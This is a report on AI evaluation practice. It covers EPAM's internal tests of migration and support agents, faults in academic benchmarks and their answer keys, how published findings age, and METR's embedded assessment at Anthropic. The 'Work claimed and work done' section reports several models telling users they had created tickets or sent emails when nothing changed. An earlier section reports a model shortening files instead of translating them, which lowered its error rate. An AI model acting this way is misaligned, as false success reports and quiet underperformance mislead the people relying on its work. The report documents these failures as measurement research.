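The second application is a chatbot that answers questions from documentation and cites its sources. The third is a support agent that responds to events in Jira (a task tracker), Confluence (shared documents) and Outlook. It can perform 15 operations, such as creating a ticket or sending an email. EPAM tests it on 49 invented events in a simulation, so mistaken emails don't reach anyone. The simulation starts from the same state every time.

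The method has eight steps:

| Step | What happens | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Define | The team chooses the data, the settings, the scoring program and the measures | Every measure has a unit and a stated direction |
| Add | The team packages the application so that the test system can run it | A short trial run must succeed |
| Plan | AI agents propose runs, and ordinary code checks and freezes the plan | A comparison of instructions must include the original ones |
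| Execute | The models run, and code computes the scores | The costs of the model and of its judge stay separate |
| Inspect | The team looks for the cause of surprising results | It checks the test before the model |
| Compare | The software sets results side by side | Conditions must match, and differences must exceed the noise |
| Decide | The software removes models that fail a requirement or that another model beats overall | A missing measurement never counts as zero |
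| Publish | Dashboards show the results, and the team watches for changes | Each panel shows one set of conditions |

Of the three applications, only the chatbot runs inside EPAM's shared test system so far. The migration and support agents still have separate setups, which EPAM plans to connect.

### Frozen plans and matching conditions

EPAM's software gives each test plan a *hash*, a short code computed from the plan's contents. Suppose the insurer plans to run two models on the same 200 letters, five times each. If someone later removes 20 awkward letters, the hash changes, so the new result doesn't appear to come from the old plan. The software also enforces limits that the AI planner may leave out. In an early run, the planner omitted an instruction to use a small subset, which would have started a test of all 1,802 files in the collection.

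A hash is weaker protection than the Stanford legal team's public registration because EPAM keeps it inside the company. Although EPAM can establish which plan produced a result, readers cannot tell how many other plans it ran.

The software also compares two scores only if they come from the same measure, the same version of the data and the same evaluation conditions. If the insurer tested one model on last year's letters and another on this year's, the software would not rank them. It also would not rank models scored before and after an upgrade to the scoring program, since a new version may mark the same answer differently.

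Testing two systems under the same conditions is not always fair, however. EPAM colleagues compared the search functions of two databases at their default settings, and one missed about 40% of what an exact search would have found. Changing two settings closed the gap. A rule that only required both databases to run at their defaults would not have prevented the false result.

### Checking the test before the model

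When a result is surprising, EPAM's team first looks for an outage or a fault in the test software. It learned to do this after a network failure produced 109 "failed" translations that no model had attempted. The test software now marks such cases as inconclusive. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that configure software environments, similarly excludes runs that broke because of the test software or the model's connection, and it discards an agent's whole evaluation if these exceed 10% of its runs.

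The team also read all 61 units that one migration run had marked as failed, and ran code on a real Oracle database where the right behaviour was in doubt:

- 27 were real translation errors.
- 14 correctly raised the same error as Oracle.
- 8 had test inputs that Oracle rejects too.
- 8 exceeded what the test software could handle.
- 4 contained nothing that PostgreSQL needed.

More than half of the apparent failures were therefore not the model's fault. But an evaluator who looks for errors in the test only after a bad score will mostly make corrections in the model's favour. EPAM reduces this bias by also checking the translations its agent accepted, many of which were wrong.

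### What does an agent that does nothing score?

If 70% of the insurer's letters describe covered losses, a program that always answers "covered" scores 70% without reading any of them. A score of 72% is then weak evidence that a model can do the task. EPAM's *null-agent check* applies this idea to agents. Before the team adopts a headline measure, it calculates what an agent that does nothing would score and rejects the measure unless the real agent does better.

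EPAM adopted the check after its own agent scored lower than an empty script. The team had been comparing the errors raised by translated code with those raised by the Oracle original. Oracle raised no error on 11 of the first 20 units, so an empty script, which also raises none, matched it on all 11. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (Grynets, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, reports that the agent matched on one.

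A model can improve its score in subtler ways by doing less. In another EPAM test, gpt-4.1-nano converted 1,802 Oracle files with a syntax error rate of 11.65%, down from 14.87% in an earlier setup that had split the files into pieces. But the model had shortened about 69 large files instead of translating them in full, and short output leaves little room for syntax errors. For one file, whose reference translation was 59.6 kilobytes, it returned 269 bytes and a remark that a complete conversion would need thorough rewriting.

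In their November paper, Grynets and colleagues tested whether a migration agent learns from past work, scoring its output by similarity to a reference answer. They added a harder baseline, a program with no model that copied the answer to the most similar training example. It scored 0.222, while the best system with a language model scored 0.163. The cause was a form of contamination, since 72% of the test units shared a reference answer with a training example. When the team separated the two sets properly, the copying program's score fell to 0.119, and the benefit of the agent's memory was no longer distinguishable from zero.

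*FDE-Bench* also reports the scores of trivial programs, including one that only fills in stock templates. These comparisons take almost no effort, and any outsider could ask a vendor for them. Models should at least outscore such programs, but that alone does not make a measure valid.

### A rule for ignoring noise

Because answers vary from run to run, EPAM repeats its tests where it can and reports a difference as an effect only if

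difference between the averages > range of the first model's scores + range of the second model's scores

Suppose model A scores 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84 in five runs, and model B scores 85, 86, 86, 87 and 88. The averages, 82 and 86.4, differ by 4.4 points. The ranges, 4 and 3, add up to 7, so under the rule this counts as no effect, even though B's lowest score is higher than A's highest.

Because the rule is so strict, EPAM has a second category, "suggestive", for differences that fail it but pass Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages. The difference between models A and B would fall into this category. A suggestive result may not justify changing the application.

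Grynets and colleagues simulated both rules, with 40,000 trials for each combination of number of repeats and true difference. The last two columns give the true difference each rule detects in 80% of trials, in standard deviations of a single run.

| Runs per model | False alarms, range rule | False alarms, Welch's test | Detectable difference, range rule | Detectable difference, Welch's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
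| 3 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 4.65 | 3.51 |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 4.4% | 5.78 | 2.09 |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4.7% | 7.17 | 1.32 |

If scores typically vary by 2 points from run to run, then with five runs the range rule needs a true difference of about 11.6 points, while Welch's test needs 4.2. More runs make the range rule less sensitive, because the gap between the best and worst run tends to widen. The authors report this serious defect but kept the rule as their main criterion. An outsider copying the method would do better to plan at least five runs and rely on an ordinary test.

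Unlike the standard error, neither rule accounts for the choice of test items. If both models give identical answers every time, their ranges are zero, and the range rule counts a difference of a single item as an effect, even in a test with only 20 items.

### 108 of 216

EPAM's strictest test used 216 units of Oracle code from 34 public example files. The team ran the originals on an Oracle database and the translations on PostgreSQL, and compared the output and errors. It counted a unit as *demonstrably correct* if the agent had accepted it and Oracle's behaviour did not contradict it, or if the agent had marked it as failed but it raised exactly the same error as Oracle.

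| | Before a round of fixes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the agent | 93 | 114 |
| Accepted, but wrong or unverifiable | 9 | 25 |
| Demonstrably correct | 98 | 108 |
| Real translation errors | 43 | 56 |
| Never attempted | 41 | 9 |

Of the 114 units the agent accepted, 89 were demonstrably correct. The agent had marked the other 19 of the 108 demonstrably correct units as failed.

Many of the wrong translations ran without an error message. One reported two collections of data as unequal when Oracle reported them as equal. Another updated a row that Oracle does not change. Such a mistake could go unnoticed for months in a company's accounts.

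PostgreSQL's acceptance of the code is also weak evidence, because PostgreSQL can install a function without checking that everything the function refers to exists. In one comparison, about 78% of the "ok" verdicts were given without that check. When the team left them out, the gap between the agent's translations and human ones shrank from 6 points to less than half a point.

In a separate test on 1,448 tasks, the agent accepted 91.9% of its own translations. Only 284 of them had been installed or run in PostgreSQL, mostly because the code fragments lacked the tables they needed. A company could have advertised the 92% to make the agent look better. The two tests used different code, so the 92% and 50% figures are not directly comparable, but only the 50% comes from a comparison with the system being replaced.

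The 50% figure is uncertain. In November, Grynets and colleagues reported that two runs of the same configuration differ by about 10 units, as much as the rise from 98 to 108. By then the count had reached 167 of 224. Much of the increase came from repairs to the test software, so the earlier figure had reflected problems in EPAM's test software as well as its agent's performance. The 50% also doesn't estimate how the agent would perform on a real company's database, which would have its own code and unusual cases.

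### Work claimed and work done

The support agent's final message often says that it has created a ticket or sent an email. In the simulation, EPAM can check such statements against a record of what changed. Six models each handled the 49 events once:

| Model | Runs that changed nothing | Of these, runs that claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 27 | 14 (52%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 11 (46%) |
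| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27 | 9 (33%) |
| gpt-5.5 | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |

gpt-4o and gpt-5.5 did about equally little, but gpt-5.5 usually admitted it. A customer who relied on the agents' messages would have had a much worse picture of gpt-4o's work than of gpt-5.5's. The difference of 14 against 2 is large for 49 events, although EPAM detected the claims with a rough method that can mistake a mention of past events for a claim.

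The number of changes does not measure quality, and EPAM had not yet scored whether the changes were the right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the most changes, 1.8 per run on average, but these included 13 new Confluence pages that nobody had requested. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent no email on any of the email tasks. Fifteen of the 49 events require an address that none of the agent's tools can find, so an honest agent has to report that it could not finish in those cases.

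The team also varied the *framework*, the software that manages an agent's steps. Average changes per run ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across four frameworks, compared with 0.5 to 1.8 across six models. But all four frameworks ran gpt-4o, which does little anyway, and all six models ran in one framework, so the team does not conclude that the model matters more than the framework in general. The framework CrewAI cut gpt-4o's false claims from 14 to 5 but used about four times as many *tokens*, the pieces of text that developers charge for.

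### One rewrite, three models

Another part of the support system sorts incoming messages by what the sender wants, using descriptions written in plain English. The team rewrote the descriptions and ran the old and new versions five times on each of three models.

| Model | Accuracy before | Change after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 89.7% | +4.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.3% | −3.4 points |
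| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.1% | 0.0 points |

*Beyond Leaderboards* uses these figures in its introduction to argue that an improvement in one deployment may do harm in another. The idea is plausible, and in the medical triage tests a change of answer format also helped in one study and hurt in the next, but the evidence here is thin. EPAM describes a set of 40 messages. The second and third models scored the same in every run, so their percentages should correspond to whole numbers of messages, but no whole number out of 40 gives 94.3% or 97.1%. Both percentages fit 35 messages (33 and 34 correct). If there were 35, the gain of 4.6 points is 1.6 messages per run, and the loss of 3.4 points is 1.2. Under EPAM's own noise rule, the loss counts as "no result".

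The rewrite helped the weakest model and had no demonstrated effect on the others. EPAM advises trying another model before rewriting the instructions, and the results support this. Replacing gpt-4.1-nano with Claude Haiku 4.5 while keeping the original descriptions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, more than the rewrite did. The person who defined the categories also labelled the messages, so the accuracies are probably higher than they would have been with an independent labeller.

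### A judge that disagrees with itself

EPAM uses language models to judge qualities that are hard to compute, such as whether a chatbot's answer is complete. When EPAM gave one judge in the migration work the same material twice, at the setting meant to remove randomness, the judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of items.

The remedy depends on how these changes are distributed. Suppose that all items are equally unstable, and that the judge gives its less usual verdict with probability q. Two calls then disagree with probability

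2q(1 − q) = 0.162, so q ≈ 0.09

If the judge is equally inconsistent on every item, taking the majority of three calls would reduce the disagreement between repeated verdicts from 16.2% to about 4%. But the disagreement would also be 16.2% if the judge were perfectly consistent on about two-thirds of the items and chose at random on the rest (0.5 × 0.324 = 0.162). Extra calls would not settle those remaining items, and a person would have to read them. An evaluator can find out which case applies by running the judge ten times on a small sample.

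A model judge can give consistent verdicts and still be inaccurate. Grynets and colleagues cite their group's earlier test of three model judges on 247 written software specifications, some of them defective. The judges' balanced accuracy, which gives sound and defective specifications equal weight, was between 0.81 and 0.89. A program that used only the specification's length reached 0.88. The judges were still useful because they named the right type of defect in 84 to 92% of the defective cases, which a length check cannot do. EPAM concluded that a judge may explain a result but should not decide it.

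The choice of model for the chatbot did not entirely follow this principle. GPT-5.6 Terra won with an average correctness of 0.995, against 0.989 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.977 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores came from a judge running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as the winner. The authors acknowledge this connection and say the lead over Claude could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). The comparison used only five scenarios, each run three times, and all three finalists passed every run. On the full set of ten scenarios, the chatbot with the winning model passed five. In four of the failures, it had not made the required search.

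### What EPAM stands to gain

EPAM sells the kind of work it tested. In May, EPAM (2026) announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic. According to EPAM's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives*, Anthropic's partner programme includes performance-based incentives for deploying Claude. EPAM has also joined OpenAI's partner network and plans to certify more than 5,000 consultants in the first year. OpenAI lists EPAM as an "Advanced Partner" and advertises its skill in modernising old systems, which includes work like database migration.

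These ties give EPAM a reason to make AI projects look worthwhile, and perhaps to favour two developers over their competitors. The results show little sign of either. Models from both partners were among the worst for false claims of success, and the authors refuse to publish an overall ranking. EPAM first reported a success rate of 50%, then concluded in a later paper that the answer to the question in its title was no, which would be an unlikely way to promote its migration service. Still, EPAM alone decides what to publish, and a detailed account of its mistakes may also persuade clients that it is careful.

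Outsiders cannot fully rerun the tests because EPAM keeps the code, data and run records. The authors do not claim that anyone else has replicated the work. They offer some data and logs from the November paper on request, but the software and code collection used in the Oracle comparison remain internal. A reader can check the arithmetic, as with the 35 messages, but not whether a particular translation was judged correctly. Mount Sinai publicly released every prompt and response, which allowed much closer scrutiny.

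### What a university would need

A university could afford the model calls. A full migration run costs EPAM $3 to $4, and converting and scoring the 1,802 files cost about $4, roughly three-quarters of it for the judge. Labour is the larger expense. EPAM's team worked through 46 rounds of fixes to the migration agent and read failures by hand. It estimates that an evaluation with control groups and repeats costs two to three times as much as one without them. A university would need programmers who know Oracle well and stay longer than a single student project.

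A university could assemble much of the same equipment, because EPAM used a free edition of Oracle and the free PostgreSQL, and tested the support agent in a simulation. People who have never run a company's support desk would find it harder to build a realistic simulation, so a university would want help from someone who has.

The EPAM paper's main result rests on public example files, and its support events are invented. Realistic private data should be EPAM's great advantage, since it has more than 1,500 clients and 650 large AI programmes. The paper describes its data as private or synthetic and dismisses contamination on that ground, but a model may well have seen the public Oracle files in training. A university could have run these particular tests almost as well. Private data also need checking. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026), an earlier EPAM paper, found that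 only 981 of 1,802 internal pairs of Oracle and PostgreSQL code ran successfully on both databases.

In a joint project, the integrator could supply working systems and a random sample of clients' code, with the clients' permission, and the university would control the analysis and publish whatever it found. The economists who studied GitHub Copilot inside three companies had a similar arrangement, though the companies controlled the study design.

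Customers can use the easiest parts of the method without a partner. Suppose a vendor tells the insurer that its agent settled 900 of 1,000 claims. The insurer can check its own payment and correspondence records to see how many of the 900 customers received a decision, then have a claims handler review 100 of those decisions chosen at random. It can also calculate the score a program would have received by approving every claim.

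## Errors and ageing in academic results

A university partner would improve EPAM's tests only if the university measures well. Academic benchmarks, like any others, can have wrong answer keys and missing statistics, and even a sound result goes out of date when developers replace the models.

### An Oxford review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading academic conferences, dated from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, GPT-4o mini cut those to 522, and 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445. For each benchmark, an expert answered a fixed list of questions, such as where the tasks came from and how the authors compared models.

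Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of these definitions contested, as often happens with ideas such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) had a widely accepted definition. The Oxford Internet Institute told the press in *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) that around half of the benchmarks lacked clear definitions of abstract ideas. This figure does not distinguish missing definitions (22%) from contested ones (37%).

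Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, which is a serious gap for anyone predicting performance in a job. About half (53.4%) came with evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest have to work out for themselves whether a lead could be due to chance.

On 46 papers that two reviewers coded, their average agreement (kappa) was 0.52, which for a yes-or-no question means they agreed about 76% of the time. The percentages are therefore approximate, but statistical testing would still be uncommon after any plausible correction.

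Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations and tried them out on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Well. It tests reasoning through grade-school problems |
| Measure only that | Partly. Slips in arithmetic can spoil good reasoning |
| Choose representative tasks | Fairly well, but it has no reworded versions of its questions |
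| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Does not apply, since the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Poorly. It has no holdout set, and models do worse on similar new questions |
| Compare models statistically | Well. The authors reported repeated runs and their spread |
| Analyse the errors | Not done |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Partly. The link from school problems to reasoning in general is unclear |

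The reviewers still consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics. They did not check its answers one by one, and other researchers have found many faults in them.

### Finding bad questions from the pattern of answers

A person can't easily reread the 14,000 questions of MMLU, the academic exam mentioned earlier. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, developed a method at Stanford for choosing which questions to reread. It rests on the *Rasch model*, a formula from educational testing:

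P(model i answers question j correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. The formula gives a stronger model a better chance on every question, so models that get one question right should also tend to get others right. A wrong answer key reverses this pattern, because strong models lose the mark for giving the true answer, while weaker ones sometimes pick the keyed option by mistake. The method flags questions whose results correlate poorly or negatively with the rest of the test.

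The team applied the method to nine benchmarks, using stored answers from 40 to 91 models for each, and had people with relevant knowledge read the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. In a clinical test, one answer key wrongly listed blood lactate as falling during intense exercise. In a Thai exam, the software that scanned the questions had apparently misread the numeral seven as three.

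Many faults were in the grading rather than the questions. The answers came from HELM, a public leaderboard from Stanford, whose grading program accepted "$7" for one GSM8K problem but rejected "$7.00". Among the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 had a fault, and about 28 of those faults came from the grading program.

An earlier team had already flagged 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as ambiguous or having the wrong answer in the key, and the Stanford method led to 16 more. After the earlier revision, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place. Its score may have changed less than that jump suggests, because the best models get nearly all of GSM8K right and a few questions can separate the top of the table from the bottom.

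Corrections often don't change how models rank. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of medical exam questions in which Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 answer keys and 125 of its objections were upheld. Removing those questions raised the scores of all 12 tested models by two to three points, but only two models, which had been tied, changed order. A wrong key that takes the same mark from every model lowers all their scores without favouring any.

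Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), the university's own news article about the method, is less reliable than the paper. It presents the best result, 84%, as if it applied across all nine benchmarks. It also says that as many as one in twenty benchmarks are invalid, but the paper's 5% figure is for questions within GSM8K.

### Twelve models against the answer key

A simpler warning sign is that every model gives the same answer to a question and the key has a different one. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint of 1 December 2026 in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for this sign. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key.

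The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other. One question with a wrong key asked how net exports and GDP change when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports.

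Earlier reviewers had found 34 of the 63 errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a set of MMLU questions that experts had checked, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contained some error, including unclear wording. In virology the share was 57%.

Looking for keys that all the models rejected also missed many errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 (40%) of the original keys. If this method catches the same share of other wrong keys, the 29 newly found errors imply about 73 (29 / 0.4), for a total of 158, or 2.9% of the questions. The real total is probably higher, because glaring errors are easier for both experts and models to catch. The gap between two models that score 95% and 96% on MMLU may therefore be smaller than the share of questions with wrong keys.

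### When agreement misleads

Suppose that 12 models each get 10% of questions wrong, independently, and spread their errors evenly over three wrong options. The chance that all 12 choose the same wrong option on a given question is 3 × (0.1 / 3)¹², which is practically zero. If all 12 chose the same answer and the answer key gave a different one, the key would almost certainly be wrong.

Real models do not err independently, because they learn from much the same text. In a test of three models that handle images, *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64 to 74% of cases, against 26 to 27% by chance. How far to trust agreement depends on three quantities:

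- e, the share of keys that are wrong
- a, the chance that all models agree on another answer when the key is wrong
- b, the chance that they all make the same mistake when the key is right

P(key wrong, given unanimous disagreement) = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

With e at 3% and a at 40%, roughly the MMLU values above, the result depends heavily on b:

| Questions | b | Probability that the key is wrong |
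|---|---|---|
| As easy for the models as MMLU | 0.1% | 93% |
| Harder | 5% | 20% |
| Very hard | 23% | 5% |

The last value of b comes from *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which compared eight candidate answers to each medical question. On MedXpertQA, a very hard test, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. On three easier medical tests, 13 to 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Twelve models from three companies would probably agree on a mistake less often than these eight answers did, but the risk of a shared mistake also grows as the questions get harder.

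A check on university physics problems had a similarly low yield. *Physics* (2025) reports 168 answers on which two Qwen models agreed with each other but not with the answer key. The researchers rederived 157 of them and confirmed six errors in the key, under 4%. Agreement between two related models on hard problems is far weaker evidence of an error in the key than agreement among 12 models from three companies on easier ones.

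Agreement among models is therefore a good way to choose questions for a person to check, but not to rewrite the answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used it this way on statistics exams, going back to the original exam wherever at most one model had answered correctly. The researchers found two wrong keys in a high school exam. The other questions they checked were hard or depended on an image or an earlier question.

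Some errors in answer keys can't be detected from the models' answers. If contamination has led a model to memorise the wrong answer, its response will match the key. Checking only the questions where models lose marks also biases the corrections in their favour, a risk EPAM took with its test software.

### Fifty findings, tested again on newer models

A result can age even when the answer key is correct. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. The Russian journalist Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, dates the findings from late 2022 to late 2025.

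For each finding, the Stanford researchers ran the same setup on the newer models and fitted a trend line showing how the effect changed with a model's release date. They then calculated

relative effect = effect on the trend line at 30 September 2026 / effect in the original paper

A value of 1 means the effect has not weakened, and 0 means it is gone. A finding counted as *expired* if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

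| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts, giving up a right answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Model judges' preference for longer answers, invented names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Model judges' preference for their own answers, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

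Queen and Zou say that most of the 50 findings had expired or substantially weakened within 15 months of publication. Only 22 had fully expired by September 2026. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner's (2026) commentary on the study, overstates the result in its subtitle, which says that most claims fail "a few months after publication". Губайловский reports that the findings that disappeared lasted about 16 months on average. The shortest-lived, that models reason too long about simple sums, lasted about six weeks.

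A finding can expire under the study's rule while the problem it describes remains serious. In 2023, researchers found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. That finding expires once the rate falls to 11% (0.2 × 55), but a lawyer whose tool invented one citation in ten would not consider the problem solved. The newest models do much better than that and rarely invent a citation.

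The 50 findings are also not a representative sample of academic work, because they are well known and many describe embarrassing failures that developers have good reason to fix. A little-known result about insurance letters might remain true for longer because no model developer has read it. The results on model judges matter most for evaluation, since the tendency of judges to favour their own answers has grown while many other faults have weakened.

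### Wrong, or true of an older model?

The 55% figure for invented citations was a finding about GPT-3.5, and better results from later models do not make it false. Stanford's legal percentages are also dated, because they describe products that the vendors have since replaced. The grading program that rejected "$7.00", however, was wrong from the start, and no newer model will correct it. The triage replication's first conclusion was also an error, which the researchers withdrew after a better test.

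The best way to tell an error from an aged result is to rerun the original model with the original prompts. If the effect returns, the finding was true and has aged, and if it does not, the first result was a mistake or a fluke. Queen and Zou's trend lines alone are not enough to tell which happened, because the oldest model in their panel came out in July 2024 and many of the papers tested earlier ones.

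Luck could account for part of the decline. Suppose the true effect in some model is 20 points, but a small study happens to measure 40. The striking figure attracts citations, which helps the paper enter a collection of widely cited findings. A careful rerun on the same model would find 20 points, a relative effect of 0.5, so the finding would appear weaker although the model had not changed.

A test of a language model can be hard to repeat because the developer may have since withdrawn the model and because results vary between runs. Angermeir et al. (2025) cite studies in software engineering, political science and medicine that had trouble reproducing earlier findings about language models.

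A true result can also support a false generalisation. Turner discusses a paper published in PLOS One in April 2026 which claims that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. The evidence comes from tests of GPT-4o. It will remain true that students beat GPT-4o, but the claim about generative AI in general may already have been false when the journal published it. The paper notes this limitation in its discussion, but a hurried reader will remember the broad claim.

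### How old the tested models are

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examines how current the models in 40 studies were at publication. The table shows four of these studies. We calculated the age for the medical cases from the dates of the model and the article.

| Study | Published | Newest model's age at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Finance exams | Preprint, December 2025 | 21 days |
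| Persian internal medicine exams | Journal, December 2025 | 118 days |
| Medical cases | Journal, January 2026 | 152 days |
| GPTutor, a tutoring system | Journal, December 2025 | 519 days |

The study of Persian exams ran its tests in September 2025, so journals can publish quickly. The Oxford study of chatbots as medical assistants, the main example in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), was slower and came out about 16 months after its last test. In law, a new version of Lexis+ AI came out before Stanford's preprint did.

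Peer review is often not the main cause of the delay. PLOS One received the paper about doctoral students in December 2025 and published it about four months later. But GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was already 19 months old when the journal received the paper. Posting a preprint at that point, as Turner recommends, would have reduced the model's age at publication from 23 months to 19.

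### Can universities keep up?

A university needs months to win a grant, recruit participants and write up a study, while a developer can replace its model in the week the paper appears. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". Checking benchmarks for errors is also expensive. To find faulty questions reliably, Truong and colleagues recommend using answers from 60 to 80 models, made by at least ten organisations and updated every quarter. Few university groups could pay for that on every benchmark they use, though reusing answers stored by a leaderboard lowers the cost. The Truong study itself had partial support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

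Preprints help when peer review is the main delay, but they also spread mistakes sooner, as the first version of the triage replication did. Turner suggests skipping peer review for results that will not last. That may be reasonable for a table of current scores, but it would be a bad choice for a medical safety claim that people may act on, because a reviewer's objection can justify a delay of a few months.

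Released prompts and code stay useful longer than scores. A result for GPT-4o is of little use to someone choosing a product in late 2026, but the test behind it may take only an afternoon to run on a new model. Queen and Zou's project depended on being able to repeat other people's setups. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes joint work by the UK's AI Security Institute and a research coalition to make this easier. Someone still has to rerun the tests, and universities reward new findings more than maintenance. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the Stanford researchers behind the method for finding faulty questions, told Stanford HAI that benchmark makers' reactions had been "mixed", with many reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

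Reruns need not be expensive. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, NinjaHawk (2026) tested daily whether Opus 5.5 was getting worse after its release. NinjaHawk first screened 2,336 questions from well-known benchmarks, running each four times. Opus 5.5 got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong, so those questions were of little use for detecting small changes. The daily test used 78 of the remaining questions. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. Each change had a standard error of 1.8 points, so the test could detect a shift of about 3.5 points, and it found none.

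Old questions eventually stop being useful, however often someone reruns them, because models master them or the facts change. A question written in 2022 about the world's most populous country would have China as its answer, so a model that now correctly says India would be marked wrong. *Living benchmarks* replace such questions, but the new ones make this year's scores hard to compare with last year's. The maintainers can keep some old questions in each round for comparison, but models are more likely to have seen those in training.

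Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, argues in the Axios article that peer-reviewed studies remain necessary because the only checks on AI development are inside the companies. Slow outside evidence is better than none, but its value depends on what a buyer wants to know. Universities are poorly placed to judge which of two products is currently better, but they are more able to design tests that others can repeat, or to discover that patients leave out symptoms when they write to a chatbot, a habit that will continue after OpenAI releases a new model.

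Academic researchers could improve their own standards with little effort. They can add an error bar or the exact version of the model to a paper without delaying anyone. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, an assessment of more than 2,000 works from 2020 to 2024, found that the checklists some conferences require from authors reduce certain bad practices but are not enough on their own.

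### The same faults in vendors' benchmarks

GSM8K, which came from a vendor, has at least 104 faulty questions out of 997. The Oxford review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it does not show whether vendor benchmarks are better or worse than academic ones in general. The two categories also overlap, because people in industry write many of the benchmarks that developers advertise, often with help from academics.

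Vendors' reports have some of the weaknesses that the Oxford team found in academic papers. Türkoğlu counted 28 reports on open-weight models that claimed something new in the model's design or training. Only 11 ran a controlled test of at least one such claim, changing only that feature and measuring the difference, and four of those tested all their claims. The untested claims may be right, but a reader cannot tell which change made the model better.

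Vendors' figures also age. *The Moving Target* tests three generations of each of four open model families, including Qwen and Mistral, on five benchmarks related to trustworthiness. Scores changed between consecutive generations by much more than chance would explain. But the documents that accompany models often give such scores without a date, so a buyer may mistake an earlier version's score for the current one's.

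A developer has the advantage of speed. It can test a model before release, publish the scores that day, and correct its benchmark without waiting for a journal. But outsiders found the errors in GSM8K because OpenAI had published the questions and answers.

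## Evaluators inside AI companies: METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

Model developers now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. How much this speeds up their research matters outside the companies too, because faster research helps a developer build its next model sooner. Anyone can download a benchmark such as GSM8K and look for faults, but the evidence for this speedup lies in unreleased models, computing budgets and staff records, which companies rarely publish.

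An *embedded evaluator* is an outside organisation that a company gives access to its internal models, data or staff under an agreement. METR, which ran the trials with open-source programmers, published an assessment as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been until late 2025. The published assessment includes this estimate, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

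### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

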